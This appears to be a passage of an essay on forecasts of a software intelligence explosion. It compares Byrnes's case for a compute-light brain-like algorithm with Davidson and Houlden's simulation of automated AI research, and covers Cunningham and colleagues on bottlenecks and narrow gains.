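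Byrnes thinks the history of language models mostly supports Christiano's side. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements in learning algorithms have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He first guessed three- to fivefold, then raised the figure after readers pointed out what he had missed. One reader listed 15 methods used in recent Chinese models that the published ablations had not tested. One of these methods, a newer rule for adjusting weights called Muon, might double efficiency by itself.

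The two sides disagree partly about which gains to count. Christiano's side takes the available data as given, so the large gains from better training text do not contradict its claim. But even on Byrnes's own figures for GPT-2, better algorithms and better use of the hardware together cut the cost about twelvefold over seven years. People were evidently not close to the limit by 2019, so "soon" has to mean a period of years.

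If the remaining improvements need 10,000 person-years, a company with 300,000 AI copies working at human speed could supply the labour in twelve days, provided experiments did not delay the work. If the current approach has few improvements left, the same copies would find them almost at once. They would then need a new idea, and more labour might not help them find one.

### A new kind of AI that needs hardly any compute

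Byrnes expects modest efficiency gains from language models and a sudden jump from whatever replaces them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues from the cortex, the outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks it learns nearly everything from scratch, including language, vision and science. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

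Since it would be a different algorithm, today's relation between compute and performance would not apply to it, just as the figures for LSTMs did not apply to transformers. Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip would be enough to run a human-level AI of this kind at human speed, and even to train it. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. Google's PaLM, a large model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which implies a few times 10<sup>21</sup> for Byrnes's AI, several hundred times less than the central estimate for thirty years of a human brain. Running on a gaming chip would also require an algorithm that doesn't need a separate number for each synapse, since the chip has only a few tens of gigabytes of memory.

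Byrnes thinks the last stage would also be short, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years from the first impressive results to an AI far better than people at almost everything. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, but he believes this imitation also limits them. The new AI would have to work things out for itself, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. By the time it could do valuable work that language models can't, its developers would already have solved the hard problems. More speed, more neurons and more copies would then take it well past human level within two years, even if it did no AI research.

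If he is right, the hardware overhang is enormous. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such an AI, and the world's chips could run hundreds of millions of copies.

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that long delays in discovery are rare, but points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that many mathematical proofs look simple only in hindsight.

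Critics' better objection is that an inefficient version would come first. A design that needed a thousand times the brain's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take 10<sup>27</sup>, only twice the largest known training run. A company with a big cluster could use it, perhaps combined with a language model, long before anyone could train it on a gaming chip, and it might automate much of AI research in the meantime. A simple idea also doesn't guarantee quick results. Language models can be explained in a few dozen pages, but researchers needed years to make a good one.

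Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires some obstacle that takes a long time to remove, and he cannot see what it would be. The critics answer that the efficiency work is that obstacle. They also argue that evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. A defender of Byrnes could answer that engineers who copy a finished machine part by part may find that nothing works until the last part is in place.

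The critics are more convincing about the timing, because companies with huge clusters have strong reasons to use a version that wastes compute. Their argument does not show that the final compute requirement would be high. Byrnes also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines or code libraries. Anthropic's claim that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research work in August 2026 is evidence against this prediction, if the company's own ratings are roughly right.

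### A forecast from three inputs

Davidson and Houlden extrapolate from recent progress rather than trying to predict a new kind of AI. They simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research at one company. In the simulation, 30 AI systems replace each researcher. Every system is as capable as the researcher and thinks 30 times as fast, so the supply of research labour rises 900-fold. They assume that compute stays fixed, that nobody pauses to check for safety, and that gains in effective compute keep improving capabilities as much as they have in recent years.

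Three inputs largely determine the result.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (*r*) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on another paper's survey, in which five AI researchers estimated that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a typical answer of 5. For overall progress to be 5 times as fast, software progress would have to be 10 times as fast, if software accounts for half of all progress and compute adds nothing extra. Asking about each source of the speed-up separately gave a figure of 28, and a simple growth model gives 15. In that model, thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast, but having 30 times as many researchers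 makes it only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

The second input, *r*, determines whether progress then accelerates. Because compute is fixed, *r* here measures the return to extra labour alone. Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

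| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for training image classifiers | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| The scale of hardware no longer grows | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on the doubling in the second row. As a check, Davidson and Houlden also estimate *r* from the efficiency of running models alone, without counting better capabilities, and get 1 to 2. This estimate leaves out the two reductions for fixed hardware. If they apply here too, the range falls to about 0.4 to 0.8, which is too low for acceleration.

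In the simplest growth model *r* never changes, and an *r* above 1 leads to infinite growth. Davidson and Houlden instead let it fall to zero as software approaches its limits. If *r*<sub>0</sub> is the starting value and *N* the number of doublings between the start and the limit, then after *i* doublings

$$r_i = r_0\left(1 - \frac{i}{N}\right)$$

and each doubling takes

$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r_i}-1\right)}$$

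times as long as the one before. Here *p* measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up research, with a median of 0.3. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would make the first doubling take about 11 days.

Progress stops accelerating when *r* falls below 1, which can happen long before software reaches its limits. If software can improve by another 11 orders of magnitude, an *r* that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 after 1.8 orders of magnitude, one that starts at 2.4 after 6.4, and one that starts at 3.6 after 7.9. In the median case, where *r* starts at 1.2, progress accelerates only slightly and briefly before it begins to slow.

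### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. They conclude that software alone will probably produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year (about 60%), but is unlikely to produce more than ten years of progress in one year (about 20%). A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, which includes growth in compute, so three years of progress from software alone take six years' worth of software improvement.

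To get three years of progress in one, software has to improve six times as fast as before, on average. The range for the initial speed-up runs from 2 to 32 and treats every doubling as equally likely, which gives about a 60% chance that it starts above six.

| Progress | Period | Probability in the simulation | Average speed-up needed | Chance that the initial speed-up is that large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
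| 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 6 | 60% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 20 | 17% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 18 | 21% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 60 | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same as if progress jumped to a new speed and stayed there, because runs that accelerate roughly balance those that slow down. The headline figure of 60% therefore mostly reflects the guess about the initial speed-up. A reader who expects research to become only four times as fast should expect about two years of progress in one year unless *r* is high. The four-month results do depend on acceleration, since no starting speed in the range would produce ten years of progress that quickly.

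Nearly all the inputs involve judgement. The starting point for *r* comes from data, but the adjustments to it are rough. The initial speed-up comes from small surveys and a simple formula for a situation nobody has seen. Davidson and Houlden admit that their estimate of the distance to the limits involves a fair amount of guesswork. The three-month doubling time began as an estimate of eight or nine months, which they shortened twice to allow for post-training and better capabilities. The assumption that *r* falls steadily could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if further gains need huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is almost at its limit.

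The forecast changes little when they allow for the time it takes to train new models. It becomes more dramatic when they simulate a gradual increase in automation, with a 32% chance of ten years of progress in one year, but that simulation also starts with a higher *r* and more room for improvement. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a radically new kind of AI.

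Three years of progress separates GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so three years of progress equals a thousandfold increase and six years a millionfold increase. For the six-year case, Davidson and Houlden use Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a company could go from 30,000 expert-level AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed. All of this assumes that a tenfold gain from software is worth as much as ten times the chips, which is doubtful where past software gains came from using more chips.

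Other forecasts differ widely. Davidson and Houlden note that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software explosion could last beyond one order of magnitude. The simulations give about a 20% chance of progress faster than in the *AI 2027* scenario by Kokotajlo and Lifland.

### Why acceleration may come in spurts

A single value of *r* that falls smoothly hides the differences between parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts much faster than others. An acceleration could end early because of the limit on partial speed-ups, which reduced AlphaEvolve's 23% gain on one kernel to a 1% gain in training. If training needs two processes that use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them, further improvements to that one soon bring almost no benefit.

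| Improvement in that process | Overall gain | Effect of a further 1% improvement in it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.5% |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 0.01% |

A feedback loop that runs through this process would have lost more than four fifths of its strength after the first tenfold improvement. Even a loop that started with twice the strength needed to sustain itself would then be too weak. The acceleration could resume only if AI learned to improve the other process as well.

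A spurt can also end because a component, such as a kernel, nears the limit of how far it can be improved. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. The first kind of work includes much of the code optimisation that is closest to its limit.

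Software progress could therefore slow long before it reached the limits that Davidson and Houlden estimate, then speed up again when AI took over another part of the work. Forethought's essay on the three types of intelligence explosion describes a similar "bumpy" scenario. In it, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and AI progress accelerates again only when AI can also improve chips and their production.

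### Gains that do not spread

An acceleration could also continue for a long time without making AI much better at most other things. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow ability to improve algorithms, *C*<sub>1</sub>, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, *C*<sub>2</sub>. Only *C*<sub>1</sub> feeds back into research. For broad abilities to accelerate as well, they derive the condition

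$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1$$

where *Ȧ* is the rate of algorithmic improvement and ε<sub>*X*,*Y*</sub> is the percentage by which *X* rises when *Y* rises by 1%. The first two terms give the strength of the research loop, and they must exceed 1 for the algorithms themselves to accelerate. The last term measures how the benefit to broad abilities changes as algorithms improve. It is negative if each gain in efficiency helps them less than the one before.

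For example, suppose that three successive tenfold gains in efficiency take twelve, six and three months, and raise broad ability by 12%, 6% and 3%. Algorithmic progress accelerates sharply, but broad ability grows by about 1% a month throughout, so someone who used the AI for other work would notice only steady progress.

Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while practical work may need data that nobody has collected. *The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the related argument that it is unclear whether models now need much less data to master a new field, because developers have mainly supplied more and better data. If models still need a large supply of data for each new field, a more efficient training algorithm will not help much in fields where data is scarce.

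Narrow gains could still apply to a lot of work. Mathematics and most programming are easy to check, and methods developed there might eventually help with work that is harder to judge. Byrnes goes further and expects any AI that is really good at AI research to have a general ability to figure things out, which would carry over to every other field. His best evidence is that the same human brain can learn physics, carpentry and company management. But AI systems already improve code and algorithms without having learned the way a brain does, so an acceleration could begin with systems that lack this general ability.
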